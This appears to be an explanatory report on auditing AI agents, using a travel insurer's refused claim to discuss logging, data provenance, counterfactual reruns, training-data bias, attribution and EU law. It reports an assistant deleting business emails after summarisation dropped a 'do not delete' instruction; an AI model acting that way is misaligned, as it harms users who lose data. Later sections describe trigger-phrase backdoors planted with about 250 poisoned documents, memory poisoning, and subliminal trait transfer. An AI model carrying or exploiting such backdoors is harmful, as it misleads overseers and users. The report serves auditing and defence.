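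Under the guidance, developers should log tool calls and their results, the plans an agent rejected, and how retrieved information affected its decisions. This is ambitious because an agent's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced it. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep the records consistent across companies. In the travel case, the coordinator would presumably be the insurer, but the guidance is voluntary and gives the insurer no power to make the scoring vendor open its logs.

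Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article does not require hash chains or signatures, so a log that an administrator could edit without detection might satisfy it.

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus has also postponed the duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's note on the proposal, lists record-keeping among the duties affected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are now in force, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

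The travel insurer may never have this duty, because the only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, and an agent that handles travel claims probably falls outside them. The insurer would still have to satisfy its insurance supervisor, and EIOPA has already issued an opinion asking insurers to keep records of their data and modelling methods.

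### Whether good records make an agent interpretable

Nian and colleagues considered making interpretability a sixth condition but rejected it because they think record fidelity "largely" captures it. This seems wrong if interpretability means understanding how a model produces its output. Their fidelity measure covers the details needed to reconstruct an action's effect on the outside world. The insurer could achieve a fidelity of 1 by logging the complete file, the version of the scoring model, the score and the time, but the score would be just as hard to explain. A small decision tree, on the other hand, is easy to interpret even if nobody records its decisions.

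The claim is little stronger if interpretability means what a reader can learn from the material. Felder and colleagues found that people understand the same text better when software organises it for them. Chan likewise distinguishes visibility from explainability, and the Singapore guidance has a separate principle, legibility, for whether people can understand an agent's decisions.

A better argument for leaving interpretability off the list is that auditors often do not need it. To check the approval rule, an auditor needs only the size of the claim, the time of the refusal and a reliable record of any approval.

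A rule against giving people higher fraud scores because of where they live would be harder to check. Even a perfect record of the refused claim would contain only one postcode and one score, so the auditor would also need other customers' scores, or a new score for the same file with a different postcode.

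## Tracing the data an agent used in a decision

An execution trace of the refused claim would show that the agent opened a customer file. To find the merge, an investigator would also need to know which version the agent opened, where its contents came from and whether anyone has changed them since. The same questions apply to everything else the agent had available at the time: the policy wording, the vendor's score, the settings and any notes from earlier work. The documented answers are the data's *provenance*. The models' training data has a separate history.

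### A common vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such histories. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes three types of thing:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a score or a letter.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as scoring a claim.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, a company or a program, so the word covers much more than AI agents.

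Tracing relies mainly on three relations, which record that an activity *used* an entity, that an entity *was generated by* an activity, and that an entity *was attributed to* an agent.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", two versions of the same thing can be separate entities. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge. Likewise, the customer's file before the merge and the file after it would be two entities, and the merge would be the activity between them.

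### Adding prompts and model calls

PROV predates agents built on language models and has no specific place for a prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it with entries for the AI agent, each use of a tool, each call to a model, the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. These go into the same graph as the ordinary steps and data around them. Some agent software already records prompts and responses, but usually in isolation, which makes an answer's effects hard to trace.

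The researchers want the graph to answer four questions:

1. What input data led an agent to a particular decision?
2. How did that decision influence the rest of the workflow?
3. Which later outputs did a particular agent interaction affect?
4. Where did wrong data originate, and through which decisions or tasks did it spread?

One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for later layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then calls OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one. The agent also receives its own previous decisions, so a bad choice on layer 2 can affect layer 3 and the layers above it, and a print can have thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer could trace the bad choice back to the prompt, scores and sensor readings, and forward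 to every layer it might have affected.

Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they used a workflow that imitates the planned one. They present five example queries but give no measurements of how complete the answers were, how much the recording slowed the work or whether it helped anyone find a real fault.

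Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that PROV-AGENT is mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models, while many models that make decisions have no prompts. The vendor's scoring model may well be one of them. For models without prompts, Alnasir would record the model version, the exact input and how software prepared it, any measure of confidence, the decision rule, and the action that followed.

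### From the letter back to the merge

For the refused claim, the main line of the graph has four links:

| Entity | Was generated by | Which used |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | The sending step | The decision to refuse |
| Decision to refuse | The comparison with the limit | The score of 0.81 and the limit of 0.75 |
| Score of 0.81 | The vendor's scoring | The merged customer file |
| Merged customer file | The merge | Two customers' records |

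An investigator can follow the links back from the letter to the second customer's records in four steps, and could follow them forward from the merge to find any other decisions that relied on the same file.

The last two links are the hardest to obtain. The vendor holds the scoring record. The merge happened in the customer database before the agent's run began, so the insurer has to connect the run to that database's history.

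The investigator also has to recognise the merge as a mistake. Insurers have good reason to merge duplicate records of one person, and a correct merge would produce a graph of the same shape. The investigator would have to open the two original records and see that they belong to different people.

### Data that was available and data that mattered

A provenance graph can record that an agent "used" a piece of data even if the data had no effect on its decision. The claims agent retrieved the policy wording, so the graph connects the wording to the run, but the agent might have refused the claim even without it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from the paint even though the painter used it.

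PROV has a separate relation, *was derived from*, for cases where one entity did affect another, but it does not specify how to establish this. W3C's companion rules also do not allow software to infer the relation from a chain. If the letter derives from the score and the score from the file, software cannot conclude from this alone that the letter derives from the file.

More detailed logging would not close this gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, explains that software can log what a step used, but finding out what the step depended on takes a further test, such as removing something and running the step again. The survey advises organisations with a limited budget to log at the level of individual steps and spend the rest on being able to replay them.

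They also distinguish data that influenced a decision from data that supported it. The merged file influenced the refusal, but the part about another person was no reason to refuse this claim.

Comparing texts would take less computation. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) matches each sentence an agent writes to the most similar passage among its inputs, without running the model again. In a small test, with 63 to 70 sentences from each of three models, the method picked the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences. It might correctly connect the fraud score in a refusal letter to the vendor's reply, but it would miss the second customer's records, which raised the score, because none of their text appears in the letter.

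In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) examined how often data matters to an agent without looking as if it should. They had a small language model answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia, then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They counted a document as helpful if, on balance, removing it led to a worse answer, a worse next search or more steps. They separately tested whether the document by itself helped a model answer the question.

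Across 23,322 observations, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.026). In 35.7% of cases, the document had helped the agent even though it looked useless by itself. For example, one question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that included the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It used her name in its next search and found the answer.

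The 35.7% figure counts any benefit, however slight, and it fell to 27.2% under another measure of apparent usefulness. It also comes from a single model, and some smaller effects may be chance variation between runs. Even so, an auditor who opens only the documents that look relevant to a decision could easily miss one that changed it.

### Rerunning the refusal

To test whether the merged file changed the decision, the insurer could proceed like this:

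1. Restore the original file, limit, instructions and model versions, and disconnect the tool that sends letters.
2. Run the claim unchanged and check that it again produces a score of 0.81 and a refusal.
3. Replace the merged file with the corrected one and change nothing else.
4. Compare the results.

The score falls to 0.62 and the agent no longer refuses, so the second customer's records caused the refusal. This holds only for the limit used in the test, because under the old limit the agent would not have refused at either score.

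The unchanged run is needed to check whether anything other than the file has changed. If the original file now scored 0.70, something else must have changed, and a score of 0.62 for the corrected version would be hard to interpret.

It also matters where the rerun begins. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that when a whole task runs again, later steps may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the change under test. Its solution is to keep everything before one decision fixed, change only what the model sees at that decision, and sample both versions several times:

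original: aₜ ~ M(· | cₜ)  changed: ãₜ ~ M(· | c̃ₜ)

Here M is the model, cₜ is its input at step t, c̃ₜ is the edited input, and aₜ and ãₜ are the actions it takes in response to each.

In the travel case, an investigator who reran only the final decision would wrongly conclude that the file didn't cause the refusal. The recorded score would still be 0.81, so the agent would refuse with either version of the file. The file affected the decision through the score, so the rerun has to start at the step where the file goes to the vendor.

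Comparing a rerun with the original gets harder as more steps are run again. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the first action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. Over the next three steps, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 22% to 28% of the time. Some of that difference was unavoidable, because the first action had to change. But once two runs are on different pages of a website, it is hard to tell which later differences the original change caused. The travel claim is easier to test than most because it has only a few steps.

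### Why a rerun may not settle the matter

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the claims agent applies its limit mechanically, one rerun may be enough. If the model weighs the score along with other material, it might refuse three times out of five with the merged file and once out of five with the corrected one. Even if the correction had no effect, four refusals in ten runs would split at least that unevenly about half the time, so the insurer would need many more runs.

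Lowering the model's randomness helps, though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that it does not make the model fully repeatable. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a more exact method, which saves the random draws from the original run and reuses them with the changed prompt. An insurer that rents its model would need the provider to save and replay those draws.

The models may also have changed. If the vendor has replaced its scoring model and kept no copy, nobody can repeat the original scoring. Engineers often preserve a program in a *container*, which packages it with the other software it needs. Alnasir points out that a container does not identify the model's weights, the random seed or the path the run took, and that calculations on specialised chips can still give slightly different results.

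Live data causes similar trouble because a clerk may have since separated the records, or the search tool may return different documents for the same question. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) repeated 50 queries 20 times each on a collection of 1,060 invented documents. A common type of search that matches by meaning returned varying sets of documents for 40 of the 50 queries. The researchers had deliberately rebuilt its index in different orders between runs, so the rate in an ordinary system could be lower. Keyword search returned the same documents every time.

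### Verifying the documents an agent reads

ContextNest is an open specification, with software from the company PromptOwl, for a document store meant to let auditors recover what an agent read. Each document has a named author and a numbered history, which hashes protect much as they protect a log. Agents can read only published versions, and in the stricter of two modes, someone other than the author must approve a version before publication. Every publication creates a checkpoint that lists the current version of every document. When an agent reads a document, the software records the version and the checkpoint, so an auditor can later rebuild the collection as it stood at that moment.

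This would suit the insurer's policy wording. A customer file is a harder case because it changes whenever new information arrives. For live data, the basic design keeps only a hash of what the agent received. An extra feature, on by default in the stricter mode, saves a copy for 30 days unless someone changes the period or marks the copy for keeping. Sulpovar and colleagues describe an auditor using such copies six months after a decision. Under the default 30-day period, however, the copy of the merged file could be deleted before the customer complained.

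Reviewers have to judge whether the data is true, because a saved copy or version number doesn't prove that it is, just as a signature doesn't prove that a log entry is true.

The evidence that it improves agents' answers is thin. The researchers wrote outdated versions of six documents that contradicted the current ones, then asked 30 questions about the differences:

| How the model's documents were selected | Correct answers |
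|---|---|
| ContextNest's selection by labels | 97% |
| Keyword search, outdated versions included | 93% |
| Keyword search, current versions only | 90% |

Each gap amounts to one question. Keyword search did slightly better with the outdated versions included, so their presence cannot explain why it trailed ContextNest overall. A more telling result is that the model, when asked about an error format, confidently gave the old answer because the search had returned the archived document. The researchers present the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark. They have not yet run their planned test of whether the software detects tampering, and they acknowledge that someone with write access could change both a document and its hashes.

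### When an agent keeps notes

Many agents save notes from one task to use in another. Suppose the claims agent had read the merged file and saved a note that this customer had a suspicious claims history. Separating the records would correct the file but leave the note, which could count against the customer in their next claim. A rerun with the corrected file would be misleading unless the investigator also removed the note.

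Wang and colleagues recommend storing each note with its source, its date, the agent that wrote it and any later changes, as well as whether the agent copied, summarised or inferred the content. The insurer could then find every note that came from the merged file and every decision in which an agent retrieved one. Without those links, a reviewer has only the note's wording and could mistake an inference for a fact.

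All the memory systems in one survey had at least partial support for tracing how agents write and retrieve notes, but none had full support for handling conflicting notes or checking notes against evidence. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves, with no independent second rater. Attackers can exploit these gaps by planting a false note through an ordinary conversation or a web page, which can then affect a decision in a later session.

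An agent can also lose information when its context grows too long and the surrounding software replaces older parts with a summary. Hou and colleagues recount an incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after this process had removed an instruction not to delete them. A full transcript would still contain the instruction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the assistant had ignored it. To trace the decision, an investigator needs the shortened text that the model received.

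## The origin and quality of training data

The insurer can correct the customer's file and rerun the refused claim to find out what the merge did. It can't run a similar test on the vendor's past investigations, which were used to train the scoring model, because they affect the score only through the model's numbers, and each investigation shifted many of those numbers slightly. The agent never read the investigations while handling the claim, so even a perfect execution trace would not include them.

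The vendor, not the insurer, has the investigation files. It has reasons to keep them private, since they contain other people's personal data and competitors would like to have them. A third company collected the separate, far larger training data for the language model inside the claims agent.

### Five separate questions about the data

Someone who asks whether training data is "good" may have any of five properties in mind, and each needs different evidence:

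| Property | Question about the scoring model's data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Whose investigations are these, and from which years? | A record of each source and of every later step, such as cleaning or merging |
| Licence | Could the vendor lawfully use them for training? | The original contract or terms, and a legal basis for using personal data |
| Representativeness | Do they resemble the claims that the agent now handles? | A comparison with all claims, and an account of how investigators chose cases |
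| Label accuracy | Were the claims marked as fraud really fraudulent? | A second check of a random sample, by people who cannot see the first verdict |
| Freedom from tampering | Did anyone add or change records to influence the model? | Hashes from the time of collection, and a list of who could edit the data |

A model could produce unfair scores even if the vendor had a valid contract for every training file and nobody had altered one since. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) mentions two sources of wrong labels, automatic rules of thumb and non-expert workers, often on budgets too small for quality checks. Fraud investigators are experts, but their verdicts are still judgements, and they may record a claimant who gives up under questioning as a fraudster.

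### How accurate records can bias a score

Investigators had concentrated on certain postcodes, and this can distort a model even if they never made a mistake. Suppose that two groups of postcodes each produced 10,000 claims and that 2% of the claims in each group were fraudulent. Investigators picked claims at random, but they checked 20% in the first group and only 5% in the second. They recognised every fraud they looked at. (These figures are only an illustration and are not part of the travel case.)

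| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 200 |
| Investigated claims | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds found | 40 | 10 |
| Fraud rate in the records | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Every record is accurate. The 50 claims marked "fraud found" were fraudulent, and for the others it is true that nobody found fraud. The error comes in when the vendor trains the model to treat "no fraud found" as "honest". The model then learns that fraud is four times as common in the first group, because

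recorded fraud rate = share investigated × true fraud rate

An auditor could check all 50 fraud records one by one and find nothing wrong with any of them.

The bias can also sustain itself. If the insurer divides next year's investigations in proportion to the fraud it found this year, it will again investigate four times as many claims in the first group and find four times as much fraud there. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct the bias.

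The size and direction of the bias in the data depend on details that probably only the vendor knows. If the vendor had trained the model on only the 2,500 investigated claims, the fraud rate would be 2% in both groups and the postcodes would make no difference. But investigators rarely pick claims at random. If they had investigated claims in the first group on slight suspicion and claims in the second only on strong suspicion, the first group would look safer in the investigated claims than it is. An auditor therefore has to know why investigators chose those claims and how the vendor treated the rest.

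### Datasheets and missing licences

That information belongs in a *datasheet*, a document that accompanies a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, based on the ones that come with electronic components. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the headings as motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. For the scoring model, an auditor would learn more about the postcodes from one honest sentence under "collection process" than from thousands of individual files.

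Someone has to write a datasheet, though, and everyone who later copies the data has to pass it on. Mahari and colleagues, a team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, examined what happens to one basic item, the licence. They audited 44 popular collections, containing 1,858 text datasets used for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a language model to follow instructions or do a particular job. For each dataset, they looked for the licence its creators had chosen and compared it with the one shown on download sites.

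More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences that the team analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's authors had chosen, often a more permissive one. (The paper's abstract gives the error rate only as "50%+".) A company could therefore carefully follow the licence on the download page and still break the original terms.

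The team reduced the unspecified share from over 72% to 30% by searching further. Much of the missing information evidently existed but had become separated from the data as people repackaged it. The audit is from 2023 and covers public datasets, so it cannot show how well a vendor documents private investigation files. Even a correctly recorded licence is valid only if the dataset's creators had the right to grant it.

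### What model developers disclose

The companies that build large models publish little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators, awarding a point for each sufficient disclosure. Five indicators concern the properties of the data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether the description would let someone else recreate it. The average score on these five was 15%, the lowest for any topic. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero on them.

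Companies averaged 31% on the twelve indicators about how they acquired their data. AI21 Labs scored 92% on these and zero on data properties, so a developer can be open about where it got its data and still not disclose what is in it. IBM earned every point in both groups and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose much more than most do.

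The average across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, and the researchers had made some of the old ones stricter. A developer with badly unrepresentative data could still earn full marks by describing it accurately.

### What EU law requires

The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The form begins with the provider, the model, and the types and overall size of the data. It then covers the main sources, including public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, users' data and text from other models. For scraped material, developers list the largest web domains rather than individual pages.

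The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A summary of this kind could help a newspaper find out whether a developer had used its website, but it would do little for the refused customer. Unlike the language model's developer, the scoring model's vendor does not have to publish one, because the scoring model does a single job and so is not general-purpose.

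Article 10 of the AI Act goes further, but it covers only high-risk systems. Their providers must use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must suit the places and circumstances in which people will use the system. Providers must also keep track of where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assumed it measures, and what is missing from it.

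They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as a fraud model whose scores determine which claims investigators open next.

Of the five properties in the table, Article 10 covers origin, representativeness and label accuracy most directly. It does not cover copyright licences, and the duty to guard against tampering is in Article 15. Article 10 applies from the same postponed dates as the Act's record-keeping duty, December 2027 and August 2028. Fraud scoring for travel claims probably falls outside Article 10 too, though EIOPA's opinion also deals with bias in data.

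### Estimating which examples mattered

If the vendor opened its data, an investigator might ask which past investigations had raised this customer's score. *Training-data attribution* estimates how a model's output would change if a particular example had been missing from its training data. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two models' outputs. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs.

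*Influence functions*, a technique from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give this formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output under investigation, and θ* stands for the numbers that the model has learned. L is the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model is. The formula has three parts, which are easiest to read from right to left:

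- ∇L(θ*, z) is the *gradient* for the training example. It gives the effect that a small change in each of the model's numbers would have on the loss for z.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the *Hessian*, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around the learned numbers. It converts the removal of z into an estimated shift in those numbers.
- ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ converts that shift into a change in the loss for z′.

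Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of removing one example, z. A positive value means the model would do worse on z′ without z.

For example, suppose a deliberately simple scoring model learns only one number, the share of past investigations that found fraud. If 20 out of 100 did, it gives everyone a score of 0.20. Without one of the 20 fraud cases, the score would be 19/99, or 0.1919, which is 0.0081 lower. With squared error as the loss, the influence calculation estimates a fall of 0.0080 without recalculating the share.

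In this example, the cases together determine the score completely, but no single case moves it by even a hundredth. An investigator looking for a single past investigation that caused a biased score would probably not find one.

### What attribution costs and how accurate it is

The formula assumes that training stopped exactly where the loss is lowest, but neural networks rarely reach such a point. The Hessian is also very large, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion learned numbers, so researchers approximate it.

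*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to test data attribution methods. Researchers can check whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, or whether it ranks known supporting examples at the top. Methods can do very well on the first test, but results on the second have been much weaker.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicted almost perfectly what a model's losses would be if some of its training data were left out. The method works backwards through the whole training run instead of relying on the finished model. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion learned numbers, many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the fine-tuning data. The correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.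 The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%.

Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for large numbers of outputs by working backwards from combinations of them. The largest language model tested had 92 million learned numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Ilyas and Engstrom's method also depends on reproducing the original run, including the order of the data and the random starting values, so the developer must have kept these.

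Sindlinger and colleagues ran the other kind of test by training pairs of small language models, one on all the data and one without the sentences that supported a given fact or grammatical pattern. They focused on what only the first model had learned, so they had good reason to think that the removed sentences had taught it. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of a method's ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact.

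Results for larger models are no better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Laura Ruis and colleagues examined models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Some of these apparent misses may be real influences, because a sentence about Warsaw that never mentions Poland could still have helped the model learn the answer. But an auditor usually wants a document that a person would accept as the source, and attribution does not reliably find such documents. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on attribution could lead to unfair payments to authors or misplaced blame.

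The vendor may not need attribution, because its scoring model is probably small enough to retrain, perhaps using only claims that investigators picked at random. If the retrained model gave the corrected file a score well below 0.62, the way investigators originally chose their cases would be a likely reason for the higher score.

### Poisoned documents that inspection would miss

The problems described so far are accidental. In *data poisoning*, an attacker deliberately places documents in the training data to make a model misbehave, often only when a particular phrase appears. Developers collect much of a language model's training text from the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish the documents where a developer will find them.

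*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, including repeats and some with larger or smaller amounts of ordinary data.

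With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

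The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If all the documents were about equally long, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Reading all of that model's training data, about 260 billion tokens, would take a person well over a thousand years at 250 words a minute, day and night.

The experiment has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an automatic filter might catch documents full of it. When the researchers planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened it. They did not test anything like making an agent skip its fraud check when a claim form contains a certain phrase. But an attacker who wanted that could write documents that look far more normal than the ones in the experiment.

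### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

An auditor who did find the right documents might still see nothing wrong with them. Developers often train one model, the "student", on text that another model, the "teacher", has produced. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested what else the student picks up:

1. They instructed a teacher to love owls, then had it write nothing but sequences of numbers.
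2. They filtered out anything that was not a number in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the numbers.
4. They asked this student about its favourite animal.

The student became much more likely to name owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

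Cloud and colleagues looked through many of the sequences and had language models search for the hidden trait, but neither method found it reliably. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to one model rather than a message anyone could read. A content filter would therefore have nothing to remove. A record of which model produced the data would be more useful, because it would at least warn a developer that the risk exists.

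*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a follow-up by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), makes the effect look more fragile. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little computing power. It trains a small addition to a model and leaves the model's original numbers unchanged. In the open models the researchers studied, the effect depended on the size of this addition and vanished when they retrained the whole model. The title goes somewhat further than the evidence, because Cloud and colleagues got strong results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

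The results also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model named the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the fine-tuning. Without any instructions, it named the wolf in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Someone who tested the student without those instructions could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

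### What tests of the finished model can establish

The insurer can test the scoring model without seeing its training data, as long as the vendor lets it submit test files. The simplest test is to change only the postcode in the corrected file and see whether the score moves from 0.62. If it does, the model responds to postcodes directly. If it does not, the model may still treat people differently based on where they live, because other details, such as the name of a local travel agency, can stand in for the postcode.

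A better test needs new labels. The insurer could pick recent claims at random from all postcodes, investigate them thoroughly and keep those that turn out to be honest. Picking claims at random would avoid the flaw in the old labels. The insurer could then compare how often these honest claims score above 0.75 in the heavily investigated postcodes and elsewhere. A clear difference would show that the model treats honest people more harshly in some places, whatever the reason in its training data.

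This test takes a lot of work. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, the insurer would need roughly 770 honest claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor retrained the model.

Tests are much weaker against poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a behaviour that appears only with its trigger. Trying every trigger is impractical, because there are 125 trillion ways to choose just three words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000. The insurer can at least test its claims agent with the exact instructions and tools it uses in practice, which would catch problems that appear only in that setting. Cloud and colleagues recommend checking more than a model's behaviour, for example by examining its internal workings.

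The insurer would have to see the contracts to know whether the vendor had permission to train on the investigation files, because no test result would show this.

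## Which policies applied, and whether the agent followed them

The refusal could have broken a rule even if the customer's file had been correct and the vendor had trained the scoring model well. The insurer required human approval for refusals above €1,500, and this claim was for €1,840. Other rules from several sources also applied to the agent.

### Six layers of policy

| Layer | In the travel case | Who can usually read it |
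|---|---|---|
| Law | Data protection and insurance law | Anyone |
| Model maker's behaviour rules | The developer's published account of how its model should act | Anyone |
| Deployer's hidden instructions | The text that tells the claims agent what its job is | The insurer and whoever built the agent |
| Written company policy | Approval for refusals above €1,500 | The insurer's staff |
| Software permissions | Whether the agent can send letters by itself | The insurer's engineers |
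| Run-time checks | A program that holds a large refusal until a manager responds, if the insurer has one | The insurer's engineers |

Permissions and run-time checks work whatever the model does. If the agent has no permission to send letters, it can't send one. The other layers work only if the model follows them or someone turns them into software. Model makers such as OpenAI, which calls its rules the Model Spec, teach models their rules largely through training, so the text of a rule may never appear in an execution trace.

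The layers can also conflict. The insurer's written policy required approval, so either someone approved the letter or the software didn't stop the agent from sending it without approval.

### In force, given, consulted, obeyed

If the insurer tells an auditor that its agent "applied company policy", it could mean any of four things:

| Claim about the rule | Evidence needed | The approval rule in the travel case |
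|---|---|---|
| It was in force | A dated version, and the name of whoever authorised it | A written rule existed |
| The agent received it | The exact text the model was given, or the settings the software loaded | Unknown |
| The agent consulted it | A log entry for reading the rule or running the check | No record |
| The agent obeyed it | An approval dated before the letter | No record either way |

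None of these guarantees the next. A rule can be in force for years in a staff handbook that nobody has given the agent. An agent can obey a rule it never received, as this one would whenever it refused a claim for €900. The agent has received a rule only if the text was in the model's context at the relevant step, because the surrounding software may have shortened that context since the run began.

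A log entry recording that an agent opened the handbook, or any other document, doesn't show that the relevant paragraph affected what the agent did next.

### The limit that changed

Because the fraud limit dropped from 0.85 to 0.75, an auditor needs a record of which version applied to each decision and the dates of each version. Without that record, the auditor might check old decisions against the current limit. If the insurer had restored 0.85 after the complaint, this refusal would look like a violation, even though the agent followed the limit it had. If the insurer had kept 0.75, earlier claims that passed with scores of 0.81 would look like missed fraud.

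Dates alone may not settle which policy version should have applied. If the customer submitted the claim before the change and the agent decided it afterwards, someone needs to have specified whether the claim date or the decision date counts.

The number in the software's settings may differ from the one the company adopted. If the insurer's written fraud policy still gave 0.85 and an employee lowered the setting without permission, the agent followed its settings but the insurer broke its own policy. An execution trace would look the same if the change had been authorized.

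### Rules that need judgement

The limit and the approval rule are both *structural policies*, which a machine can check against recorded facts. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Their framework covers only such rules. They describe rules that depend on meaning, such as not disclosing information that could identify a customer, as an open problem.

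"Treat customers fairly" is a rule of this harder kind. The insurer could turn parts of it into structural rules, such as requiring the agent to stop if a file contains two dates of birth, or requiring staff to answer a complaint within ten days. These rules are worth having, but no list of them can cover every way of treating someone unfairly.

Researchers who test agents face the same difficulty. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, uses one language model to simulate the customer and another to grade how well the agent handled the case. That may be the only affordable way to grade thousands of judgement calls, but each grade is one model's opinion of another model's decision. Two sensible people might disagree about the same return, and no recorded fact would settle who was right.

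### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Structural rules have a more basic problem, which is that the record may lack a fact they depend on. For the approval rule, the verdict depends on what the log contains about approval:

| What the log contains | Verdict on the refusal of €1,840 |
|---|---|
| A manager's approval, timed before the letter | Comply |
| A manager's approval, timed after the letter | Violate |
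| A request for approval that the manager rejected | Violate |
| Nothing about approval | Undecidable |

Nian and colleagues turn the last row into a general proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule π requires, and let S be the steps of the run that could help to decide it. For each step s, F̂(s) is the set of fields that an auditor can recover from the log L. Then:

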